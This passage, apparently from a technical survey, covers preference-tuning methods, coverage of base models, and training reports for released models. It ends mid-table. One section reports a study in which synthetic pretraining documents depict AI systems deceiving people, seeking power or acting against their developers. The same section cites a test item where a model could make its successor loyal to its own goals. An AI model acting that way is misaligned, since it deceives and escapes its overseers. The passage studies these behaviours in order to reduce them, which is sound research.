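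The choice of single reference also made little difference, even though the largest was 28 times the size of the policy. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the preference pairs provide most of the training signal and that the reference only keeps the text coherent.

That seems to contradict the four-point gain from the Mistral swap, but Wu and Echarghaoui trained on only 5,000 pairs and measured length-normalized ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, not the quality of generated answers. As the earlier measurements show, ranking accuracy is a poor guide to what a model writes. Their results are a good reason not to use several references, but only weak evidence that the choice of a single reference doesn't matter.

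### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

All these methods keep the basic DPO loss, so when the reference ranks a pair wrongly, the pair's weight can still shrink before the policy corrects the ranking. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Suppose that β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but its margin is 2 above the reference's, so the weight has already dropped to σ(−2), or 0.119.

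Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces the reference margin in the loss with

max(0, reference margin)

Hybrid-DPO is also called HyPO, a name it shares with Song and colleagues' unrelated method, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples. Hybrid-DPO treats the reference as neutral on pairs the reference ranks wrongly and changes nothing on pairs it ranks correctly. In the example, the weight becomes σ(1), or 0.73, and stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

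The example exaggerates the problem at the values of β that work best. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main comparison of the two losses, and at that setting the same margins give a weight of 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 under Hybrid-DPO. For DPO's weight to fall to 0.119 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability, the reference margin would have to be −200. Margins that large occur mostly when the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, and they affect far fewer pairs than the example implies.

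Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B from the same SFT checkpoint with identical settings, changing only the loss. The change raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3 to 28.8 and the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. DPO with an added SFT term scored only 26.1 on AlpacaEval 2, even after a search for the term's best strength.

In the main results, Hybrid-DPO beat DPO by a relative 41% on average. That version also used a reference already tuned with SimPO and required a slightly larger margin on every pair. The table shows the effect of each change separately on Llama 3 8B after SFT.

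| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 |
| Hybrid-DPO, SFT model as reference | 28.8 |
| With the extra margin | 29.3 |
| With the SimPO-tuned reference | 33.2 |
| With both | 34.7 |

Yuan and colleagues also computed margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs for the base, SFT and SimPO-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The stronger versions misranked fewer pairs, but even the SimPO-tuned model misranked about 45%. They conclude that this puts "a practical ceiling" on what improving the reference can achieve.

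The 45% figure doesn't establish such a ceiling. It comes from total log-probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer responses, whereas SimPO trains a model to rank responses by their average log-probability per token. Many of the 45% may be pairs whose chosen response is longer. The policy can also learn to rank pairs correctly that the reference ranks wrongly. In Liu and colleagues' β experiments, lowering β raised the policy's ranking accuracy far above the reference's, though its answers didn't always improve.

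The last table is more direct evidence against a ceiling at this level. Switching to the SimPO-tuned reference added 4.4 points to Hybrid-DPO, about as much as the new loss had added to DPO. No run combined that reference with the ordinary DPO loss, so the experiment can't show whether a better reference helps only with the new loss.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Hybrid-DPO has a drawback when a preference label is wrong and the reference model ranks the two responses correctly. DPO limits the damage in this case because its weight on the pair fades, whereas Hybrid-DPO keeps training the policy until its ranking matches the wrong label.

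### Training without a reference

Hybrid-DPO in effect uses no reference on at least 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs, and other methods drop it for every pair. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the practical reason to drop it is that a reference doubles the memory and the number of forward passes that training needs. This matters most when the reference changes during training, because a developer with a fixed reference can compute its margins once and store them.

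SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length and asks for a minimum gap γ between the two:

loss = −log σ( β · [average log π per token of y_w − average log π per token of y_l] − γ )

With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, which Pan and colleagues found best for two of their models, the weight falls to 0.5 when the chosen response's tokens are, on average, about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected one's. ORPO instead combines an imitation loss on the chosen response with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one. Both methods replace the reference with another form of regularization.

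Liu and colleagues prove that the DPO loss without the reference corresponds to maximizing reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety. The optimal probability of a response is then proportional to exp(reward/β) alone, so being rare under the reference no longer lowers the probability of either good responses or nonsense. There are about 10^940 possible responses of 200 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. At β = 0.1, a single good response would need a reward more than 200 higher than that of the gibberish to get half the probability.

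Real runs don't end up there because they start from a fluent model and take a limited number of steps. The Mistral model trained with this loss still improved, to 12.84, but its responses became very long. Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the token that ends a response. DPO made that token's probability differ more clearly between chosen and rejected responses, while the loss without a reference changed it more drastically but less selectively. They also tried a reference that isn't given the prompt, which scored 13.63. The full reference scored highest, at 16.25.

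Comparisons with ORPO depend on how carefully the developer tunes DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO scored 14.7 with a comparable Mistral model, which is higher than the 13.42 of the Zephyr model, trained with DPO at β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 that DPO reached at β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues took the ORPO score from the benchmark's public results instead of retraining the model, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

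SimPO is a stronger competitor. Yuan and colleagues found that it beat DPO on all four models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Pan and colleagues found that it won on the two models trained on standard UltraFeedback pairs but lost on the two Instruct models, whose pairs came from their own samples. They suspect that length explains the difference. Chosen and rejected responses differed in length by 47% on average in the standard pairs but by 22% to 30% in the models' own samples, where SimPO's length correction therefore had less to correct. Part of SimPO's advantage may come from that correction, which a developer can also add to DPO.

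Dropping the reference removes a limit on how far training moves each pair. Take two pairs with starting margins of −100 and 100, and β = 0.1. In ordinary DPO, both start with a gradient weight of 0.5, which falls below 0.01 once the margin has risen by about 46. Without the reference, the first pair starts with a weight near 1, which falls to 0.5 only after the margin has risen by 100 and below 0.01 after about 146. The second starts with a weight near 0, so training barely moves it. The largest changes then fall on the responses least like the model's own writing, where side effects on other text are hardest to predict. Keeping the reference gives partial protection, because it covers only the responses in the dataset.

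Pan and colleagues, citing SimPO's developers, say that dropping the reference increases the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities, and narrows the range of workable settings. Yuan and colleagues' tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics suggest that the loss of earlier abilities is small with well-chosen settings. SimPO's average was 0.5 to 1.9 points below DPO's on three models and 0.4 above it on the fourth. The clearest drop was on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where accuracy on the commonsense test Winogrande fell from 77.3% to 76.4% with DPO and to 72.5% with SimPO. Accuracy fell almost as far, to 73.3%, with Hybrid-DPO, which keeps the reference only where it agrees with the labels.

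## Experiments with stronger base models and curated pretraining data

Most of what a model can write comes from pretraining, so a different base model or different pretraining text can make good responses more likely before any fine-tuning begins. Changing the reference in the DPO loss adds no good responses to the data, and SFT adds only those that someone has collected. Few experiments measure the effect of a different base model or different pretraining text after preference tuning. Most stop after SFT or continue with reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

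### The coverage profile

Developers usually judge pretraining by the loss on held-out text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that a different quantity determines how useful the model is for later training. They call it the coverage profile:

coverage profile at N = share of the data's responses for which π_data(y|x)/π(y|x) ≥ N

Here π_data is the distribution the training text came from, and π is the model. A lower coverage profile is better. A coverage profile of 3% at N = 100 means that 3% of responses drawn from π_data are at least 100 times less likely under π than under π_data.

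N corresponds roughly to the number of responses a developer samples for each prompt before keeping the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that this method's shortfall in success, compared with a policy that solves the task, is on the order of the coverage profile at N, measured against that policy. A low profile is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this kind of sampling to work. They don't prove the same for reinforcement learning, and they note that nobody yet knows the minimal conditions for it.

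The loss is closely related to the profile, but it does not show how often a model gives responses far too little probability. Apart from a constant shared by all models, the loss on whole responses equals the average of log(π_data/π). The profile measures how often that logarithm exceeds log N. Suppose model A gives 1% of the data's responses probabilities e^500 times too low, model B gives 10% of them probabilities e^20 times too low, and both fit the rest well. A's average is about 5 and B's is about 2, so B has the lower loss. At N = 1,000, however, A leaves 1% of the responses uncovered and B leaves 10%.

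Chen and colleagues' main theorem explains why ordinary pretraining often gives good coverage. On each response that the model leaves uncovered at N, its log-likelihood is at least log N lower than the true distribution's. If a model left 10% of responses uncovered at N = 1,000, these would lower its average log-likelihood per response by about 0.7, and the other responses could offset only a limited amount of that loss. So with enough data, the best-fitting model can't leave many responses uncovered. The resulting bound avoids the direct dependence on response length that makes loss-based bounds so pessimistic.

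The guarantee is weaker for responses that are rare in the data. If one document in a thousand answers a question in an unusual way, and the training set has 500 documents on that question, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the unusual answer. In that case, a model that copies the frequencies in its training set gives that answer zero probability, but the coverage profile is still only 0.1%. The profile can therefore be low even if the unusual answer is the good one and the model never produces it.

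Chen and colleagues assume that good responses are reasonably common in the data. The failure bound is the profile divided by the share of correct responses. If 10% of responses in the data are correct and the profile is 0.2% at N = 100, sampling about 1,000 responses per prompt fails roughly 2% of the time. The bound becomes useless when only one response in a million is correct. Adding suitable text might fix that, but better training on the same text can't.

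### A falling loss and worsening coverage

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes. In two of the layers, two nodes led onward, and in the other six only one did, so there were four valid paths. The training data showed one path per graph, chosen by one of two rules. In 90% of the graphs, the path used nodes whose parity (odd or even) matched the layer number's. In the other 10%, it used nodes of the opposite parity. A feature of the graph indicated which rule applied, but the model could not learn to compute that feature.

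As training continued, the loss kept falling, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse. This happened because the model improved on the common kind of graph by giving up the paths for the rare kind. As a simplified example, suppose the model has only two paths to choose from, one for each rule, and can't tell which rule applies.

| | Splits probability 50/50 | Splits probability 90/10 |
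|---|---|---|
| Average loss per path | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Coverage profile at N = 4 | 0% | 10% |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The second model has half the loss and a much better pass@1, but it is worse at finding the right path in ten attempts. The damage is mild, since the rare path still has a probability of 10%, which preference tuning could easily raise. As with SFT checkpoints, choosing the model with the lowest loss can be a mistake, but this mechanism alone doesn't reduce the probability of good responses to one in a million.

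The experiment also resembles fine-tuning more than pretraining, because the model first trained for 200,000 steps on an equal mix of three kinds of graph, and coverage worsened in a later 50,000-step run on the 90/10 mix.

### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Nobody can compute the coverage profile directly for ordinary text, because π_data is unknown. Chen and colleagues get around this by comparing the candidates with one another:

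1. Each candidate model computes the probability of every response in a held-out set.
2. For each pair of candidates, the developer counts the share of responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability.
3. A candidate's score is the highest such share, taken over all its rivals.
4. The candidate with the lowest score wins.

In the two-path example with N = 4, the 50/50 model gives the rare path five times as much probability as the 90/10 model does, so the 90/10 model scores 10%. The 50/50 model scores 0% because the 90/10 model never gives a path more than 1.8 times as much probability as it does. The tournament therefore selects the 50/50 model, whereas selecting by loss would favor the 90/10 model. On the graph task, the tournament also selected checkpoints with better pass@N than those with the lowest KL divergence from the data.

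Because the tournament uses only probabilities, it takes much less compute than measuring pass@64 for every checkpoint. Its guarantee is loose, though. If the best candidate leaves 1% of responses uncovered at N = 100, the theorem guarantees only that the winner leaves at most a few percent uncovered at N = 1,000,000. A more complicated version, which also samples from the candidates, tightens the bound under stronger assumptions.

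The tournament also can't detect a weakness that all the candidates share, which is the case that matters most. If every candidate almost never gives a certain good response, they can all still score well. The tournament can therefore find the best of several checkpoints but can't show that any of them is good enough. The paper tests the tournament only on the graph task.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

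Base models usually improve with more pretraining, but the one trained on the most text is not always the best one to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the other checkpoint on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed roughly as well as a model pretrained on half as much text.

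Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint, so a single badly chosen setting doesn't explain the drop. But the checkpoints came from one pretraining run, in which the learning rate changed over time. To remove that complication, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on different amounts of text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of general text, and the same was true of fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate.

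More pretraining improves the model but also makes it easier to damage during fine-tuning, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighs the improvement. A smaller fine-tuning learning rate delays that point, but it can also limit what the model learns from fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) is a later study of how learning rates affect this damage.

OLMo-1B had been trained on around 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the best use of computing power according to an earlier analysis. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Larger models may avoid the decline, or they may reach it later in training.

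These experiments measured general ability after fine-tuning, not how often the models gave rare good responses. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work. The link to preference tuning is indirect. If a fragile base model forgets more during SFT, the resulting reference model may have lost responses that the base model could give.

### Two base models under the same reinforcement learning

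*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of about the same size, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored similarly low at first. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

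To find the difference in how the models worked, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect four behaviours in the responses: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama from the start. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B generally showed them more often than the small Llama, but it still rarely abandoned a failed approach, so a larger base model doesn't guarantee all four behaviours.

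Comparing the two models can't establish the cause, because their pretraining differed in many ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before repeating the reinforcement learning.

| Examples used before reinforcement learning | Result for Llama |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions that show the behaviours, including backtracking | Matches or exceeds Qwen |
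| The same behaviours, but only wrong solutions | About the same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30% to 35% |

The results with wrong solutions are the most informative. These examples taught Llama no correct answers, but they made it likely to search in a way that sometimes finds one, which reinforcement learning could reward. The results with placeholder text show that extra length alone was not enough. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring these behaviours.

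This result supports the case for coverage but makes coverage harder to measure, because the probability of a useful method mattered more than the probability of a correct answer. The two models started with similar success rates, so a developer who measured only pass@1 would have expected similar results.

Examples from one game may not help with other tasks, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing the pretraining text. They continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages from the OpenWebMath collection, filtered to contain more of the four behaviours. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. They still tested it on Countdown, so the experiment shows that general text can supply the behaviours but not how far they help with other tasks.

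It is less certain that a base model must show these behaviours beforehand. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives examples of checking and backtracking from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after reinforcement learning with no additional SFT. That model was larger and already instruction-tuned, and a few examples don't establish how common the behaviours became. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) notes that most recent models set subgoals, while checking and backtracking are more typical of models trained for long reasoning. Developers with a newer base model may therefore have fewer of these behaviours to teach.

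### Adding documents about good behaviour

The closest test of pretraining data followed by preference tuning is from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They asked whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it takes the role of an AI assistant. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The four versions differed in their text about AI:

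- The unfiltered model used the data as it was.
- The filtered model used data from which a list of keywords had removed most text about AI.
- The misalignment model used the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' intentions.
- The alignment model used the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

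The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text. They took many forms, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, and often explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues based 2,671 of the questions on articles and the other 1,503 on textbooks. They wrote synthetic documents only for the questions based on articles.

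All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs (the paper elsewhere gives 259,922 and 150,000). The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last three columns show results on the article questions after DPO, with different instructions at the start of the prompt.

| Model | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | After DPO, no added instruction | After DPO, "AI assistant" | After DPO, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
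|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Alignment added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The alignment documents had a large effect, including on questions with no matching documents. Before fine-tuning, the gap between the unfiltered and alignment models was 35.5 points on the article questions. After SFT and DPO, it was 21.7, 28.6 or 24.2 points, depending on the instruction, so 61% to 81% of the gap remained.

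The misalignment documents had a much smaller effect, and it reversed after SFT and DPO, when that model chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added the misalignment documents only near the end of base training, the tuned models chose the misaligned action more often than the unfiltered one, about 45% of the time with no added instruction.

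### What SFT and DPO did to the difference

Preference tuning two models to the optimum with the same reward and β multiplies their odds of a good response by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds should stay the same. Before fine-tuning, the odds of the aligned action were about 1.2 for the unfiltered model and 9.9 for the alignment model, a ratio of about 8. After SFT and DPO, with the "AI assistant" instruction, the odds were 1.4 and 7.1, a ratio of about 5.

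The two models therefore became more alike, as expected if both imitated the same SFT data. The comparison is rough because it averages over many questions and the prompts differed slightly before and after fine-tuning. The paper's main results also don't separate the effects of SFT and DPO.

The later training may have changed the models too little to erase the difference. Tice and colleagues used β = 5. In the standard DPO loss, this is an extremely strong penalty on moving away from the reference model. With a reward gap of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by only 1.2. If the loss instead averages log-probabilities over the tokens, as some recipes do, β = 5 is equivalent to about 0.025 for a 200-token response, which is a weak penalty. In that case, the result would be much stronger evidence that the difference survives preference tuning.

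Also, the safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, not to avoid deception or power-seeking. Tice and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason the alignment model became slightly worse after SFT and DPO. It also means the experiment doesn't compare pretraining with equally well-targeted SFT or preference data.

With no added instruction, the released models OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 17.3% and 15.2% of the time, close to the alignment model's 13.2%. Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model chose it 34.9% of the time, even though they had copied most of OLMo 3's later training. The OLMo models also averaged about 0.65 on general benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. A stronger base model may therefore bring much of the same benefit without special documents, although OLMo 3's later training also included reinforcement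 learning, which Tice and colleagues left out.

### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

Filtering lowered the base model's misalignment rate on the article questions by 14 points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. After SFT and DPO, the benefit of filtering shrank to 4 to 10 points. Combining the two methods lowered the base model's rate to 4.2% but made no consistent difference after DPO. With no added instruction, the combination gave 15.6%, slightly worse than the 13.2% from adding good examples alone.

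Adding text works better than filtering for rare responses, probably because filtering barely changes how common they are. The keyword list removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which can raise the overall share of any remaining kind of document by at most about 10%. A kind that makes up one in a million documents would still make up about one in a million. Adding 1% of new text on the subject would raise its share to about one in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold increase. Filtering can have a larger effect within a narrow subject, where it may remove most of the competing examples, but it can't add good ones.

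The filter was also crude, removing neutral and positive text about AI, including news stories and technical articles, along with the negative text. The model trained on the filtered data therefore had little information about how an AI system might behave in a dilemma. Tice and colleagues point to earlier studies in which including some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models after fine-tuning, perhaps because the models had learned to recognize it.

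Filtering can still keep a model from acquiring dangerous technical knowledge, and Tice and colleagues cite earlier work that did this successfully. That is a different aim from making a good response more common.

Tice and colleagues also found that generally positive text was a poor substitute for text about the behaviour they wanted. They tried stories with kind and reliable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but these worked far less well than documents about the dilemmas in the test. Too much of the stories may have been plot and scenery, or a model of this size may not transfer behaviour from everyday scenes to serious dilemmas.

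### What the test leaves out

The aligned action was never rare in this experiment. The unfiltered base model chose it 55% of the time, and every question listed it as one of two options. The results show that pretraining can shift a model's choice between two listed options and that much of the shift survives DPO. The experiment didn't test whether pretraining data can make a model often write a response that it would otherwise almost never write.

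The question format may also make the method look more effective than it is. The synthetic documents described the situations in the article questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions. The results on the textbook questions show that the alignment model had learned more than answers to particular questions. But these were still short dilemmas with two options, which Tice and colleagues acknowledge are much simpler than long tasks with tools.

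After fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four models gave bad answers on unrelated subjects, and the alignment documents did not consistently protect against this. By contrast, the alignment model kept its low misalignment rate after further fine-tuning on harmless code and multiple-choice questions.

Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. The alignment model also lost some general ability. It averaged 0.45 on seven benchmarks after DPO, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model, and its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. It is unclear whether the effects would be the same in much larger models or after reinforcement learning.

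### Cost and the case for a new base model

A developer can add documents without repeating pretraining. Tice and colleagues also tried adding them only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end.

| When the alignment documents were added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After DPO, no added instruction | After DPO, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
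| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The extra stage worked almost as well as adding documents throughout and used less than a tenth of the synthetic text. The base model's score was a poor predictor of the tuned model's score. Adding the documents only during midtraining produced a better base model than adding them throughout, but a clearly worse tuned model.

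Training each model from scratch took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000. If GPU time scales with the number of tokens, the extra stage would take about 36 GPU-hours and SFT about 145. DPO took 30 GPU-hours on newer GPUs. These figures leave out the cost of writing the documents and the extra compute per token needed to train on long texts. Continued pretraining on a small, targeted set can therefore take no more GPU time than SFT, although the developer then has to repeat SFT and DPO. Training a new base model takes more than a hundred times as much GPU time, but the developer can avoid this if someone else has released a suitable one.

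SFT is usually the better first choice when a developer has good responses to the relevant kind of prompt. It worked for Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model. Continued pretraining makes more sense when the missing behaviour should appear across many subjects, or when there is plenty of relevant text but few example responses.

Cleaner data, or more of it, is unlikely to help if the model can't learn what the examples teach. In Chen and colleagues' graph task, the training data always showed the right path, and a more capable model could have worked out which rule applied. The small transformer never did, so it could only split its guesses between two paths. More examples of the same kind would not have fixed this within the available training. The remedy in such cases is a larger or better-trained base model, or possibly much longer training.

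A developer can check for this limit before paying for a new base model. If SFT on good responses lowers the training loss but the model still almost never succeeds on new prompts of the same kind, the developer can fine-tune another base model on the same data and compare the two. A short run of reinforcement learning or preference tuning on each is also worthwhile, since Qwen and Llama looked equally weak on Countdown until training began.

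## What developers of released models report

Developers who release models must combine all these choices in one pipeline, often with far more data than the experiments used. Their training reports describe the starting model and data for each stage, and the best reports also give the model's scores after each stage. This evidence is observational, because developers include a stage when they expect it to help and seldom retrain the model without it.

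### InstructGPT and the usual sequence

SFT followed by preference tuning became the usual sequence with InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its GPT-3 models. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), early versions learned only from human demonstrations. OpenAI then asked people to compare its models' outputs and used their preferences as the reward.

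*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that people preferred the InstructGPT models to much larger base models guided only by a prompt. That comparison tests the whole tuning sequence against no tuning, so it can't show how much SFT contributed. The textbook says the final step usually includes a KL penalty towards a reference, and that developers usually repeat the sequence because they keep updating the preference data and the reward model.

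### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its training data and a checkpoint from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions. Think reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

The SFT stage for the 7-billion-parameter Think model used 2.27 million examples, mostly written by the larger reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The DPO stage used 200,000 preference pairs, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct model used 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 172,000 reinforcement learning prompts. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models' scores after each stage, averaged over three runs.

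| Benchmark | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, RL | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

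DPO nearly tripled Instruct's AIME score, but it may have done this partly by restoring ability that SFT had hidden, rather than only by making rare successes common. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which solved 58% of those problems when it could reason at length, and SFT on direct answers may have hidden much of that ability. The developers chose this starting point deliberately, and in a test on an intermediate version of Instruct, it raised the average over ten benchmarks after SFT from 44.5 to 47.8.

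Ettinger and colleagues also used the chosen responses in two ways, both starting from the same development checkpoint of Think. The averages below cover ten benchmarks.

| Further training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

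Further SFT lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO raised the average. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks. A change in subject matter may partly explain the drop, since mathematics and coding problems made up about two-thirds of the original SFT data but only about a fifth of the preference pairs. But DPO used the same prompts and still improved mathematics and coding, so the model must have learned something from the contrast with the rejected responses that it did not learn from imitating the chosen ones.

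This comparison is good evidence that DPO can help after SFT has stopped helping. It provides little evidence about poor references, since the checkpoint was already strong.

Ettinger and colleagues also compared starting points for reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the average rose from 70.1 to 71.9 for the SFT checkpoint and from 72.7 to 74.1 for the DPO checkpoint. They chose the DPO checkpoint and report that the SFT one never finished ahead, but their table shows it narrowly ahead on two of the ten benchmarks. Each score comes from a single run, however. The DPO checkpoint had also learned from 200,000 additional pairs, so the comparison shows the value of an extra stage with extra data, not of one order over another.

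The DPO checkpoint had a higher pass@k on the AIME problems at every k up to 32, even though its token entropy was lower. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that pass@k predicts the result of reinforcement learning. But 32 attempts are too few to tell whether DPO made new problems solvable.

For Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues kept responses short by removing chat pairs whose two responses differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. They suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning. That stage had no KL penalty and therefore no reference model.

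### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), training used GRPO with rewards for correct answers and for the required format. The model's scores and response length increased during training. SFT is therefore not always necessary before reinforcement learning on checkable answers, provided the base model already solves some of the problems.

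R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so the developers trained a second model, R1, with a longer sequence. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the approximate amounts of data and adds that the first stage was also meant to make early reinforcement learning more stable:

1. SFT on thousands of curated examples of readable reasoning.
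2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on about 600,000 correct reasoning responses, sampled from the model after stage 2, and 200,000 examples of other tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

R1's developers added the curated examples and the language reward at the same time, so the examples alone may not explain why R1 is readable. R1-Zero was not rewarded for readability beyond following the required format, so its poor readability does not show that readable responses were too rare for reinforcement learning to find.

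The third stage is a large-scale example of filtering a model's own samples. It depended on the second stage, which had made correct responses common enough to collect hundreds of thousands of them. Preference tuning came last, after two rounds of SFT.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a model whose attempts gave reinforcement learning nothing to reinforce. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, so reinforcement learning could begin. This matches the arithmetic on rare successes and suggests that a small number of examples can be enough when the problem is mainly the form of the model's answers.

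### Apertus 1.5

Among the 2026 reports, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues) gives unusually detailed scores by training stage. (This is not the group that compared DPO with PPO.) Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its developers continued pretraining an earlier version, then ran SFT on 3.7 million text examples and a much larger set of images.

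SFT lowered the smaller model's score for finding information in documents of 262,144 tokens from 54.8 to 8.3, so the developers added a second SFT stage with long documents. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 349,000 prompts, most of which had checkable answers.

Preference tuning came after reinforcement learning, whereas in Olmo 3 it came before. The developers kept the prompts from Olmo 3's preference data but discarded the responses. For offline DPO, which uses a fixed dataset, 24 models wrote new responses and a large model scored them. The best response to each prompt became the chosen one and the worst became the rejected one, giving 245,898 pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 8 or 12 responses to each prompt during training, and a smaller judge model picked the best and worst.

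The 8-billion-parameter model had a final training stage to align it with a published charter of values. A judge model wrote feedback on a response, and the model being trained learned to assign that response the probabilities it would have assigned with the feedback in its prompt.

| Model and measure | SFT | After RL | After DPO | After charter stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
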